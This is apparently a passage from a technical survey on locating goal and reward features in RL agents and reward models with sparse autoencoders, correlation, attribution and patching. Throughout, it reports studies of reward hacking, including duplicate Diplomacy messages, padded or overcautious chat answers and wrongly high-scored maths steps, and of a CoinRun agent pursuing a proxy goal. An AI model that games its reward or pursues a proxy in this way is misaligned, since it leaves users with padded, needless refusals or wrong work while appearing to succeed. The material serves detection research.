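Any correlation must then come from the critic's mistakes. To find features that respond to surprises, a researcher has to record them one step later, once the agent has seen the outcome. This should favour features for events such as a narrow escape or a level that ends sooner than expected. The advantage also averages to zero over the policy's own actions, so a researcher has to look at each action separately to learn which features accompany good decisions.

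In language models trained without a critic, subtracting the average reward for the same prompt removes the effect of the prompt's difficulty from the advantage. Without this step, a feature for easy arithmetic would correlate with reward simply because the model gets easy questions right.

### Which goal does the reward point to?

The coin and wall features in the table have identical scores because they are always on together. In a value ranking, which of two such features gets more credit depends on chance in training. A correlation with reward gives them the same score whichever one the network relies on. It would also give that score to a third object at the end of the level, even if the network ignored it.

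Moving the coin breaks the tie between the coin and wall features, but the new ranking doesn't help to find a proxy goal. The environment still rewards the agent for collecting coins, so on the new levels a feature for touching the coin would correlate almost perfectly with reward. This would be true even in Koch and colleagues' agent, which collects coins only when it happens to run into them. The wall feature would rank lower, although the wall or the direction it lies in is closer to what that agent pursues. The designers' goal determines what earns reward, and the agent's behaviour affects only how often it receives it.

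A researcher who suspects that the agent has the goal of reaching the end of the level can define a separate reward for reaching it and correlate features with that reward. This can help locate a suspected goal, but it is less useful for discovering a goal the researcher hasn't thought of.

Ranking features by return can sometimes reveal a proxy that ranking by immediate reward would not. In the game of keys and chests, the agent received reward only for opening chests, so a feature for holding a key would correlate only weakly with immediate reward. It should still correlate with return over the next few dozen steps, since the agent usually went on to open a chest. Nobody appears to have tested this.

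### Surprise as a target

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test of features chosen by a reward signal. It studied Llama 3 70B, originally trained only to predict text, as the model solved small reinforcement-learning problems described in its prompt. In the first task, the model chose left or right to enter one of two states, then chose again to receive points. It played 100 runs of 30 episodes, and the researchers made random choices for it in the first seven episodes of each run.

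Llama has no critic, so the researchers fitted a Q-learning model to its choices and used that model's temporal-difference errors as the target. The Q-learning model explained the choices better than a version that used only immediate reward. The researchers also collected activations from variants of the task in which the rewards or the effects of actions changed halfway through. These changes produced large temporal-difference errors, giving the target variation that it lacks when an agent always succeeds.

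The researchers trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each of Llama's 80 blocks. The best match was a feature in block 34, with a correlation of 0.58. Setting it to zero made Llama earn significantly fewer points and behave less like the Q-learning model. Setting the least correlated feature in that block to zero didn't make Llama's choices any less like Q-learning. Multiplying the best-matching feature by −10 instead made features in later blocks track Q-values and temporal-difference errors less closely.

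In the second task, Llama predicted the moves of 50 Q-learning agents on a five-by-five grid. Demircan and colleagues chose four features from different blocks, each with a correlation of at least 0.75. Zeroing them made the predictions much worse, while zeroing the least correlated features in the same blocks made little difference.

These results show that a correlation can find features that affect behaviour. The control is fairly weak, though, because a feature with almost no correlation with the error may do very little in the task. A stricter comparison would use an equally active feature, or one that tracks immediate reward. The autoencoders were also specific to each task.

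A feature of this kind falls short of being a goal feature. It responds when things go better than expected, whatever the model is trying to achieve, and in the first task the prompt had told Llama to collect points. In the third task, which had no rewards or goals, Llama read a random walk through a network of 15 named points and predicted the next point. A temporal-difference error can also measure surprise about which points come up later, and one feature had a correlation of 0.60 with that error. Zeroing the feature lowered accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. So a feature can track temporal-difference errors and affect the model's predictions without being related to reward.

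### Behaviours that rise with reward

Reward and behaviour both change during training, so a feature can rise along with reward without helping to earn it. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide an example in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the language model Qwen3-235B to negotiate and play the board game Diplomacy. A second model, Gemma 3, read the game transcripts, and the researchers recorded which of its roughly 262,000 dictionary features were active on the agent's text. These features can describe what the agent wrote, but because they belong to Gemma 3, researchers can't ablate them in the agent.

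The researchers correlated each feature with the training step, not with reward. They summarised the feature's activity in each game in four ways (whether it was ever active, and its maximum, average and sum) and used two kinds of correlation. In a run where the agent improves steadily, many of the same features would also correlate with reward.

One feature was active when the agent sent duplicate messages. The reward function gave 0.02 for each message during movement phases, so sending duplicates was an easy way to get more reward. Another feature was active on duplicate diary entries, which received no reward. Both behaviours became more common late in training, and a plain text search confirmed the counts. Yan and colleagues interpret the diary entries as reward hacking that spread to a similar action, but a general drift towards repetitive text could also explain them. Under either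 explanation, ranking features by reward over training would put both near the top, although only the duplicate messages were rewarded.

The researchers also compared this run with one that failed to improve. A feature for correctly using the command that ends a phase began to differ between the two runs at batch 6 of 25, but their rewards diverged only at batch 9. Correlating activity with reward in the same batch would understate the importance of a skill that takes time to increase reward. With only one successful and one unsuccessful run, it is hard to know whether the feature would predict success in general.

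Yan and colleagues also tested whether the behaviours they had found were useful by adding ten descriptions, derived from groups of features, to the prompt of an untrained model. Its average game score rose from 38.20 to 43.65. They report ten games per condition and a test statistic of 2.91, but that statistic matches twenty games per condition. With ten, the same averages and spreads give about 2.06, just short of the usual threshold for significance. Because the ten descriptions were tested together, even a clear gain could not be attributed to any one feature.

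### Right and wrong answers to the same question

Comparing answers to a single question removes some of these confounders. If reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a share $p$ of the answers is correct, the covariance between a feature and the reward is

$$\mathrm{cov}(f_i, y) = p(1-p)\,\big(\bar f_{i,\,\text{correct}} - \bar f_{i,\,\text{wrong}}\big).$$

The covariance is therefore the difference between the two averages multiplied by a factor that shrinks as answers become nearly all right or nearly all wrong.

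Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEPO*, use a contrast of this kind to train language models. In ordinary training on questions with checkable answers, every token of an answer gets the same advantage. Their method adjusts it token by token. It first describes each token by its feature strengths in a fixed sparse autoencoder and compares it with the tokens of other answers to the same question, giving more weight to the closest matches. Let $s^+$ be the token's average similarity to correct answers and $s^-$ its average similarity to wrong ones. The score is

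$$S = b\,(s^+ - s^-), \qquad b = \frac{2\min(n_{\text{correct}},\, n_{\text{wrong}})}{n_{\text{correct}} + n_{\text{wrong}}}.$$

The factor $b$ is 1 when half of the answers are correct and 0.25 when one in eight are correct. After rescaling, the method adds a multiple of $S$ to the token's advantage. A question whose answers are all correct or all wrong adds nothing.

The researchers averaged each feature's score over the tokens on which the feature was active. In geometry questions, features for spheres, coordinates and volumes scored highest, while features for "if", punctuation and filler pronouns scored lowest. In algebra, a feature for words such as "calculate" scored highest. The ranking mostly brings up features for the question's subject matter, and nothing in it indicates what the model is trying to achieve.

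The signal is still useful for training. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 38.68% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks when trained with it, compared with 35.56% with the standard method. The same comparison on raw activations gave 36.53%, and reversing the sign of the score gave 25.48%.

Zhao and colleagues also checked whether the score responds to correctness when the rest of the answer stays the same. Another model edited single steps, for example changing $8 \times 3 = 24$ to $8 \times 3 = 25$. In 304 edits that introduced an error, the score of the edited tokens fell by an average of 0.58 standard deviations. In 120 edits that fixed an error, it rose by an average of 0.16. When the original model continued from an answer with a new error, it reached the right result 17% of the time, down from 74%.

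This is good evidence that the token scores track correct reasoning. But the researchers edited the text rather than the features, and a wrong step can change hundreds of features at once, so the experiment can't show which of them led the model to the wrong result.

### Amplifying features to earn reward

Researchers can also use reward in a causal test, by strengthening a feature and checking whether the model receives more reward. *Control Reinforcement Learning* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2026) automates the choice of feature. A small policy network takes Gemma 2 2B's activation at each token as input and selects one feature to amplify by adding a multiple of its direction. The policy network learns from a reward based on the quality of the final output, while Gemma's weights stay fixed.

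The effect varied a lot between tasks. On ambiguous questions designed to reveal social bias, accuracy rose from 60.17% to 65.86%. Amplifying a random feature gave 58.36%, and amplifying the most active feature gave 59.94%. On HarmBench, a test of refusing harmful requests, the score rose from 41.46% to 49.12%, but always amplifying the most active feature gave 48.03%. The starting score had a standard deviation of about 9 points across three runs.

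The gain on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU was about 3 points, and most of it seems to come from getting the model to answer with one of the four permitted letters. Forbidding all other outputs raised accuracy to 55.19%, compared with 55.55% for the learned method. A feature that raises reward may therefore fix the format of an answer without improving the model's choice of answer.

The features' labels were a poor guide to their effects. Cho and colleagues found that amplifying a feature labelled "emotional relationships" helped with speed calculations, while amplifying one labelled "mathematical notation" failed on some arithmetic. A researcher who kept only features with sensible descriptions could easily discard the "emotional relationships" feature.

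This method finds features that would help with the researcher's task if they were stronger, whether or not the model normally uses them for it, which is different from finding the agent's goal. In the agent that runs past the coin, rewarding the policy network for coins would probably favour features that push the agent towards coins. Rewarding it for reaching the right-hand end might find features that carry the proxy goal, but again the researcher would have to suspect that goal first. For each prompt, the method starts with a small set of features, such as frequently active ones, and adds others only after they become active, so it could miss a feature that matters only in unusual states.

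### Why a correlation does not fix an effect

If the coin and wall features always have the same strength in the records, many ways of weighting them fit equally well, as they did for the value estimate. Deleting the coin feature would have a different effect under each weighting, and no statistic calculated from the records can show which weighting the network uses.

Guo and colleagues prove this for observational scores in general, including correlations, differences between averages and the coefficients of linear probes, which are regressions of an output on a feature. The simplest case has two prompts with activations $x_1$ and $x_2$. Choose a direction $v$ at right angles to $x_1 - x_2$, and replace the output function $F$ with

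$$F_t(x) = F(x) + t\,v\cdot(x - x_1).$$

The added term is zero for both prompts, so every observational score stays the same. But it changes the slope along $v$ by $t$, which can be any number, so an intervention along $v$ could have an effect of any size and either sign. The same holds for any set of recorded activations if the average change an intervention makes lies partly outside the directions in which those activations differ.

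In their experiments, more than 99.9% of the typical steering change lay outside those directions. This is less surprising given how few prompts they compared at a time. They compared prompts within groups that shared a task, an answer and a length, and each group they evaluated had at most eleven prompts. Eleven activations can differ in at most ten dimensions, while the models' layers had between 768 and 4,096. For a game agent with 256 units in a layer and a million recorded states, few directions would be completely unexplored. The remaining problem would be features that never vary separately, such as the coin and the wall.

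A researcher with access to the network can calculate the missing slope with a backward pass. Guo and colleagues use this to explain why a probe's prediction differs from the gradient's. Let $\bar u$ be the average change that an intervention makes to the activation, $g$ the average gradient of $F$, and $C$ the covariance between the change and the gradient across prompts. The linear estimate of the effect is then

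$$L = \bar u\cdot g + C.$$

The probe's prediction can be written as $P = v\cdot\beta$. Here $\beta$ is the slope from regressing the output on the whole activation, and $v$ is the change one would normally see in the whole activation when the feature changes by that amount. Subtracting gives

$$P - L = \underbrace{v\cdot(\beta - g)}_{\text{curvature}} \;+\; \underbrace{(v - \bar u)\cdot g}_{\text{omitted variables}} \;-\; C.$$

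The curvature term, called the Stein residual, arises because a line fitted across prompts can have a different slope from the function at each prompt. The second term arises because other features usually change along with the chosen one, while the intervention leaves them unchanged. The third matters for ablation, where the size of the change depends on how active the feature was.

They give a small example of each. The last column shows the actual average effect of making the whole change:

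| Term responsible | Activation and output | Change | Probe | Linear estimate | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature | $x = -1$ or $1$, $F = x^3$ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Omitted variables | $H = (X, X)$, $F = x_2$ | Add 1 to $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Covariance | $x = 0$ or $2$, $F = x^2/4$ | Set $x$ to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

The second row is the coin and wall example again, with $x_1$ as the coin feature and $x_2$ as the wall feature. The output depends only on the wall, so the coin has no effect on the output even though it correlates perfectly with it. In the third row, the probe's prediction happens to be correct and the linear estimate is twice as large as it should be. The formula explains only the gap between the two predictions, so an experiment is needed to establish which is closer to the true effect of a large change.

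### How large the gap was in language models

Guo and colleagues ran such experiments on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, using one sparse autoencoder per model. The eleven tasks were short completions involving facts, arithmetic, antonyms and the like. The output was the log-probability of the correct answer, not a reward.

In one of their examples, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". FDFI, an observational method that tries to account for dependence between features, ranked one feature first of 39 for this task, but removing it only changed the probability to 0.353. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, although this changed the activation much less. The researchers chose the example from a task where selection by attribution had done better than FDFI, so it doesn't show how common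 the problem is.

Across all the tasks, they first steered with features by small amounts. For the features with the largest probe coefficients, the coefficient was typically about 130 to 400 times the real effect. The gradient was closer to the real effect than the coefficient was in all 380 cases. When they steered by as much as a feature's highest observed activity, the gradient usually still had the right sign. At five times that amount, the gradient's error was more than half its estimate for 65% to 74% of the features FDFI had selected.

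The researchers then ablated single features. Where the ablation had an effect, the gradient predicted its sign in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe. Random guessing would get about half right. The probe did worse because it read only the last position in the prompt, where many features are never active. For those features, it predicted no change, which the researchers counted as a wrong sign.

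This makes the comparison look worse for correlation than it is. Guo and colleagues also tried probes that average over all prompt positions, which almost eliminated these blind spots. The averaged probes still overestimated the effects, and their sign disagreed with the linear estimate in 16% to 54% of cases, which at the upper end is no better than chance.

A ranking can be useful even if its predicted effects are too large, so comparing the features each method selects is more relevant here. The researchers used each method to choose up to ten features per task, then ablated each set as a whole on held-out prompts. The sets chosen by attribution had larger average effects than those chosen by correlation in all 28 combinations of model and task, and larger average effects than those chosen by the difference between averages in 24.

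The comparison with FDFI was less clear. Attribution did better in 23 of the 28 combinations, but FDFI was better on average for Gemma 2 2B, and the confidence interval for the overall difference included zero. The test also suits attribution, which selected its sets to maximise the predicted average effect on the same output. The test doesn't show that the features attribution selects would be better candidates for a goal that affects behaviour over many steps.

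The OpenAI comparison of attribution with changes in activity and Arad and colleagues' work on steering support the same conclusion. In Arad and colleagues' terms, a correlation is closer to an input score than to an output score, because it depends on when a feature is active. But neither they nor Guo and colleagues studied an agent collecting rewards from an environment. The theoretical problem remains in an agent, but the size of the gap could be quite different.

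### What correlation can still find

The usual argument for correlation is that it takes little computation. Computing correlations for the whole dictionary requires only one forward pass per state and a few running totals per feature. That is much less computation than ablating every feature, but only modestly less than attribution, which adds a single backward pass.

A stronger argument for correlation is that it works when no gradient can be computed. A game's reward may arrive hundreds of steps after a decision, and most games provide no gradient from the reward back to the network's activations. A learned reward model has gradients, but only for its own prediction of the reward. Correlation also works when a researcher has only transcripts, as in the Diplomacy study.

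Ranking by received reward can also find features that single ablation misses because the network is redundant. In the earlier example with $V = \min(1, c + w)$, single ablation and the gradient both rank the coin and wall features last. Their correlation with immediate reward in the 100-step levels is 0.30, which ranks them far above most of the dictionary. Because the two features are always active together, a researcher might also think to ablate them as a pair, which would reveal their effect.

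The same ranking would include many features that the network doesn't use, and with a large dictionary some would appear by chance. If two million features had nothing to do with return, the largest correlation over 1,000 independent episodes would still be about 0.16. Recording more steps from the same episodes helps less than the number of steps suggests, because all the steps of an episode share its outcome. Rarely active features can have even higher correlations by chance, since a feature that is on in only three episodes can rank high if those three happened to go unusually well.

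## What do reward models show about splitting a score into features?

The reward for training a chat model often comes from a second neural network, called a *reward model*, rather than from fixed rules as in a game. Researchers can split this network's activations into features too, and calculate how much each feature adds to the score. The calculation is exact in the last layer and needs no gradients or ablations there, but in earlier layers it can miss most of a feature's effect.

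### An exact sum

A reward model is a language model whose word-predicting output has been swapped for a linear head. The head reads the activation at the last token of an answer and turns it into one number. Developers train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, of which people preferred one, $y^+$, to the other, $y^-$. The loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(y^+) - r(y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}},$$

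which is small when the preferred answer scores well above the other. The developers then train the chat model to write answers that score highly.

Let $w$ be the head's weights. With a dictionary for the activation that the head reads, the score splits like the output of any linear head:

$$r = \text{constant} + \sum_i f_i\,(w\cdot d_i) + w\cdot\varepsilon.$$

The number $w\cdot d_i$, the head alignment from earlier, is the feature's weight, and it is the same for every answer. The product $f_i\,(w\cdot d_i)$ is the feature's contribution, which also depends on how active the feature is. Here are three imaginary features in two answers to the same question:

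| Feature | Weight | Strength in A | Strength in B | Contribution to A | Contribution to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults the reader | −3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stays on topic | 0.4 | 10 | 10 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Uses a bulleted list | 0.2 | 6 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

The insult feature has by far the largest weight but contributes nothing, because neither answer is insulting. Staying on topic contributes the most, but it adds the same amount to both answers' scores. The list feature has the smallest weight but accounts for the whole difference of 1.0 between the scores.

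Which ranking to use depends on the purpose. Ranking features by contribution helps explain a score, and ranking them by difference in contribution helps explain a preference between two answers. Ranking by weight is useful for anticipating reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the reward. A feature with a large positive weight may contribute nothing to current answers, but a chat model could learn during training to activate it.

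The error term can reverse the ordering given by the features. If $w\cdot\varepsilon$ is −0.7 for A and 0.5 for B, B scores 0.2 higher even though the features favour A.

### Keeping the error out of the score

One solution is to build a reward model that has no error term. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* with a design called SARM. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of Llama 3, using only the last token of each sentence, where they expected to find more abstract features. They then discarded the later layers, froze the encoder and attached a linear head directly to the feature strengths, so the score, $r = \sum_i z_i w_i$, depends only on what the encoder captures.

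Training used about 80,000 ordinary preference pairs, without labels for particular faults. The largest SARM model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a model picks the better answer, while a conventional reward model with 7.5 billion parameters scored 71.8. So reading the reward from dictionary features does not have to make a reward model less accurate. SARM's score fell to 68.4 when a randomly initialised layer replaced the trained encoder.

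In Zhang and colleagues' examples, a feature for calculations and programming got a weight of 0.00080, and one for harmful advice got −0.00088. The two other example weights are of similar size, so how much each of these four features changes an answer's score depends mainly on how strongly the feature is active.

In SARM, multiplying the weight of one safety feature by a constant raised scores for safe answers to safety-related prompts and barely changed other scores. But changing a weight can only affect answers on which the feature is active, so this result mostly confirms when the feature is active. SARM is also a new model, so its weights don't show what an existing reward model has learned.

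Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, keep the error term but train the autoencoder to make it small where it matters:

$$\lVert a - \hat a\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,(w\cdot a - w\cdot\hat a)^2.$$

The second part is $\lambda\,(w\cdot\varepsilon)^2$, which penalises only the errors that change the score.

The reward they split is a reconstruction, because their method assumes that a researcher can sample answers from a chat model before and after its training but has no access to the reward model. They train a new network to pick out the trained model's answer from a set that also contains four answers by the original model, and use its score as an estimate of the reward that produced the change. In tests with five known reward models, the rank correlation between the reconstructed and true scores was 0.81 to 0.89. New chat models trained on the reconstructed rewards won 46% to 49% of comparisons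 with the models trained on the true rewards, where 50% would mean equal quality.

### Features that stand out in bad answers

To find the features behind reward hacking, Beigi and colleagues need examples of it. They average each feature's contribution over known hacked answers and call the result $\bar H_i$. They then compare it with the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of the same contribution over the autoencoder's training data:

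$$H_i = \frac{\bar H_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

The method flags a feature if $\bar H_i$ is positive and $H_i$ is above 2.

This flags features whose contributions are unusually high in hacked answers, which aren't always the ones that inflate the score most. Suppose a feature for filler normally contributes 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and averages 0.6 in hacked answers. Its $H_i$ is 2.5, so the method flags it. A feature for thoroughness normally contributes 3, with a standard deviation of 1, and averages 4.5 in hacked answers. It adds three times as much extra reward as the filler feature, but its $H_i$ is only 1.5.

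In a chat model that had learned to write overlong answers, the method flagged 22 features, including ones for restatement, unnecessary caveats and padding. In an overcautious model, it flagged 19, for refusals, hedging and safety phrases. The researchers then used the flagged features' total contribution to detect hacked answers. The AUROC, which is the probability that a hacked answer gets a higher detection score than a normal one, was 0.86 to 0.91 in three test cases, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 for simple rules such as answer length.

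Beigi and colleagues also retrained the overcautious model with a penalty on the flagged features. It then refused 8.2% of harmless requests, down from 23.4%, and still refused about as many harmful ones. This is good evidence that the features matter to the training signal. But the alternatives they tested were general remedies such as a length penalty, so the experiment doesn't show how much better the flagged features were than others from the same dictionary. The method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled hacked answers, and they acknowledge that this limits its use against unanticipated kinds of hacking.

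Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, also start from labelled faults. They studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution to a mathematics problem. They labelled a step as hacked if it was wrong but scored highly, and compared each feature's average strength in hacked steps ($\mu_1$) and all other steps ($\mu_0$):

$$t = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2/n_1 + \sigma_0^2/n_0}}.$$

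Here $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_0^2$ are the variances, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of steps. They selected features with $t$ above 4 or below −4. To correct a score, they set the selected features to a range of values, ran the reward model for each, and averaged the resulting scores, weighted by how common each value is. If the score were linear in the features, this would be the same as mean-ablation.

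The correction lowered the scores of hacked steps by about 0.04 on average and left those of normal steps nearly unchanged. Applying the same correction to random features had almost no effect. When the corrected scores guided the search for solutions, average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on the MATH benchmark and from 77.9% to 79.5% on the easier GSM8K.

A high $t$ doesn't mean that a feature has a large effect, because $t$ grows with the amount of data. With 1,000 hacked and 100,000 normal steps, a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations is enough to pass the threshold. The comparison group also consists largely of steps without errors, so a feature that correctly detects errors could pass too, and neutralising it would make the reward model worse.

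### Contrasts without labelled faults

Ordinary preference pairs can also provide a contrast. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained reward models on about 102,000 pairs concerned with safety, and a dictionary of 16,384 features on a layer three quarters of the way through. For each feature they added up its activity over all the chosen answers ($h_i^+$) and all the rejected ones ($h_i^-$), and computed

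$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C},$$

where $C$ is the average of $h_i^+ + h_i^-$ over all features. It keeps features that are hardly ever active from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated the top features for their relevance to safety, and the researchers kept the 32 with the highest rating.

This score doesn't use the head's weights. Like the correlations with received reward, it measures when a feature is active, not what it does. The top-ranked feature shows how this can mislead. GPT-4o described it as capturing the promotion of harmful or discriminatory material, but its score of 0.59 means it was much more active in the chosen answers, which were supposed to be the safe ones. The feature may respond to the topic of harm, which refusals can also mention.

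Shi and colleagues tested the 32 features by using them to choose training data. They flipped the labels of the 5% of pairs in which the features most favoured the chosen answer, then trained a new reward model with one billion parameters. Its safety score fell from 92.3 to 71.8, while its score for general chat rose from 89.4 to 91.3. Flipping the labels of random pairs left safety at 92.8. Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest feature scores raised safety to 94.2. The features are good at identifying the pairs from which a reward model learns safety, but the researchers didn't switch any off to see whether the original reward model relied on them.

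Comparing high- and low-scoring answers can also pick up differences unrelated to quality. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) compared 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward pieces of reasoning. The high-reward ones were also longer, so any feature that tracks length would stand out.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, avoided this problem by having a language model write 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one with Markdown formatting and one without. They selected ten features whose activity rose strongly and consistently with the formatting, and set them to zero in six reward models. This raised the models' accuracy by 7.3 points on average when the wrong answer was well formatted and the correct one was plain, but lowered it by 5.1 points when the formatting favoured the correct answer. Some of this change may come from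 losing the error term, since passing activations through the autoencoder without removing any features changed scores by about 0.65 to 1.14. Matched pairs give a much cleaner contrast, but someone has to suspect the bias before writing them.

### Direct and total effects

Sun and colleagues found most of their formatting features in layers 1 to 3 of a 32-layer network. In those layers, a feature's weight gives only its *direct effect*, which goes straight to the head. The *total effect* also includes the feature's influence through later layers.

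Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared the two in the reward models Skywork and ArmoRM. The comparison used whole sublayers, not dictionary features. Each model has 32 layers with an attention sublayer and an MLP (a feed-forward sublayer) in each, making 64 in total. The direct contribution was the dot product of $w$ with a sublayer's output at the last token. For the total effect, Nadaf replaced the sublayer's output on the preferred answer with its output on the rejected one and measured the change in score. These are the rank correlations between the sizes of the two:

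| Answer pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

In Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs had the largest direct contributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91), but the largest patching effects came from the first MLP (30.31), the second MLP (11.53) and the first attention sublayer (6.09).

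A mismatch of this kind is to be expected. Suppose patching changes a sublayer's output at the last token by $\delta$. Ignoring the final normalisation, the direct and total effects are, to first order,

$$\text{direct} = w\cdot\delta, \qquad \text{total} \approx w\cdot(I + M)\,\delta.$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents the direct path to the head, and $M$ represents all the paths through later layers. $M$ is zero for the last MLP, but for the first it covers 62 later sublayers and can easily dominate. Patching earlier tokens adds more paths, because attention carries information from them to the last token. So even if both measurements are perfect, direct contributions can be largest late in the network while total effects are largest early.

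For the same reason, the result doesn't refute gradient attribution, which Nadaf didn't test. The gradient at a sublayer already contains $M$, because backpropagation follows every later path to first order. Gradient attribution can still be wrong for large changes, as Zhang and Wang found in ordinary language models. They left the study of any extra error from a sparse autoencoder's own nonlinearity to future work.

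Some of the patching numbers also look doubtful. Nadaf reports that the late MLPs had almost no patching effect and attributes this to redundancy, with parallel paths making up for the loss. That can't explain the last MLP, since only the normalisation and the head come after it. One possible cause is that the patch overwrites only the positions that both answers have. If the preferred answer is longer, its last token keeps its own output, and because the head uses only that token, patching the last MLP has no effect. Another possibility is that the 5.60 is a contribution to one answer's score that the other answer shares, like staying on topic in the example above.

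The effect of 30.31 is suspicious for the opposite reason, since the two answers in Skywork's helpfulness pairs differed in score by only 6.4 on average. The patch works position by position, so the tenth word of one answer receives an output computed for the tenth word of another. A large drop may occur because the later layers could not process this mixture properly, rather than because the first MLP encodes the preference for helpful answers.

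The evidence is also limited. Nadaf used one answer pair for each row of the table, and patching all 64 sublayers took about 30 minutes per pair. ArmoRM weights its 19 objectives differently depending on the prompt, so the single direction used for it, an average of all 19, only approximates the real head.

In another experiment, Nadaf added directions for six concepts, such as agreement and verbosity, to Skywork's activations. Ranking the directions by their alignment with $w$, which ran from 0.340 down to 0.245, gave the same order as ranking them by their effect on the score. This would follow from the arithmetic if the directions were added just before the head. "Confidence" and "hedging" both raised the score, so the directions may also have shared something that their names don't capture.

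Nadaf hadn't yet run the version with dictionary features, and listed it as the next priority. For a dictionary on the last layer, direct and total effects are equal, so the result is already known. The weak correlations therefore don't count against SARM or the reward splitting in *IR3*, where the head reads the features directly, but they are a reason not to rank features in earlier layers by head weight alone.

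### From reward models to value heads

An agent's value head is usually linear too, so a dictionary on the head's input layer splits the value estimate in the same way. The extra term that Beigi and colleagues added to the autoencoder's loss would also work here, with the value head's weights in place of $w$.

The meaning of the features may not carry over from reward models to value heads. A reward model scores a complete answer, while a value head predicts future rewards, so its output depends on the time remaining. The two game states in each matched pair would therefore have to be equally far from the end of the level, or contrasting them would pick out features that represent scenery.

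A more serious difference is that a reward model represents the training signal, which the trained policy may not have adopted as its goal. In CoinRun, a perfect breakdown of the reward would contain only the coin, yet Koch and colleagues' agent ran past it. A chat model's goal could also differ from its reward. Nadaf leaves open whether removing a concept from a reward model's head would also remove it from a policy trained on the edited scores.

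Reconstructing the reward from behaviour gets closer to the policy, because it starts from what the model does. But Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that different rewards can lead to the same policy. On ordinary CoinRun levels, for example, rewarding the agent for reaching the coin could produce the same policy as rewarding it for reaching the end wall. The features also belong to the reconstructed reward network, so a researcher can't switch them off in the agent. The value head often shares layers with the policy, which lets a researcher remove a feature from those layers and watch what the agent does.

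## What do patching and whole-episode tests add?

Patching can show which features carry a particular difference between two situations, such as which object a robot is reaching for. Running whole episodes shows whether changing a feature alters where the agent ends up or only its next move. These tests come closer than any one-step score to the working definition of a goal feature. But an edit can redirect an agent without revealing what it was pursuing, and many effective edits push the network into states it never reaches on its own.

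### From one step to a whole episode

An edit that changes the next action may not change the outcome. In an open room, a maze agent can step up and then right, or right and then up, and reach the same square. But at a fork, changing one step can send the agent into a branch it never leaves.

If the edit stays on for the whole episode, small effects can add up. Suppose it causes a mistake on 1% of steps and a single mistake ruins the episode. The agent then fails 63% of 100-step episodes and 95% of 300-step episodes. If it can always recover from a mistake, it fails none of them. A one-step score could be the same whether or not the agent can recover.

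A standard identity in reinforcement learning describes the difference. Let $\pi$ be the original policy, $\pi'$ the edited one, and $J$ the expected return from the start of an episode. Then

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t A^{\pi}(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

where $A^{\pi}$ is the advantage of an action under the original policy. Swapping one good route for another adds nothing, because both actions have an advantage of zero. The average runs over the states that the edited agent reaches, which may be quite unlike the recorded states used to compute the ranking.

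The identity holds for any reward function, so a researcher can also score the edited episodes with a reward for a suspected proxy goal. In the CoinRun agent, a feature would be a good candidate if removing it stopped the agent from heading for the end wall but not from dodging buzzsaws. If removing it stopped both, the feature might only be needed for movement in general.

The effect of an edit also depends on when it is made. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) removed dictionary features from GR00T N1.5, a robot policy of the same kind as OpenVLA. Removing them early in the episode lowered the success rate by 29.7 percentage points, nearly as much as removing them throughout (30.5 points). Removing them in the middle or late part lowered it by about 14 points. An average over all recorded steps would give the early steps no extra weight.

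### Choosing the second situation

Activation patching gives a score of exactly zero to any feature that has the same strength in both situations, so the features it can find depend on which second situation is chosen.

Suppose a researcher takes a CoinRun frame and moves only the coin. If no feature changes the agent's actions when patched between the two frames, that is evidence that the agent is ignoring the coin. But a feature for the end wall would also score zero, even if it makes the agent move right, because the wall is the same in both frames. To find that feature, the researcher would need a pair of frames in which the wall differs.

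*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) uses such pairs to separate what a robot is looking for from where that thing is. Two objects lie at opposite ends of a table, and the instruction tells the policy, MolmoAct2, to pick up one of them. The researchers patched three parts of the network, each time with activations from a situation in which the arm should reach for the opposite end:

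| Where they patched | What the patch changes | Dictionary features needed, on average | Share of the full patch's effect on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object's name in the instruction, layer 3 | Which object the robot looks for | 3.5 | 81.9% |
| Image positions covering the table, layer 7 | Where each object appears to be | 36.3 | 97.3% |
| Position from which the action is read, layer 23 | Where the arm should go | 1.0 | 98.2% |

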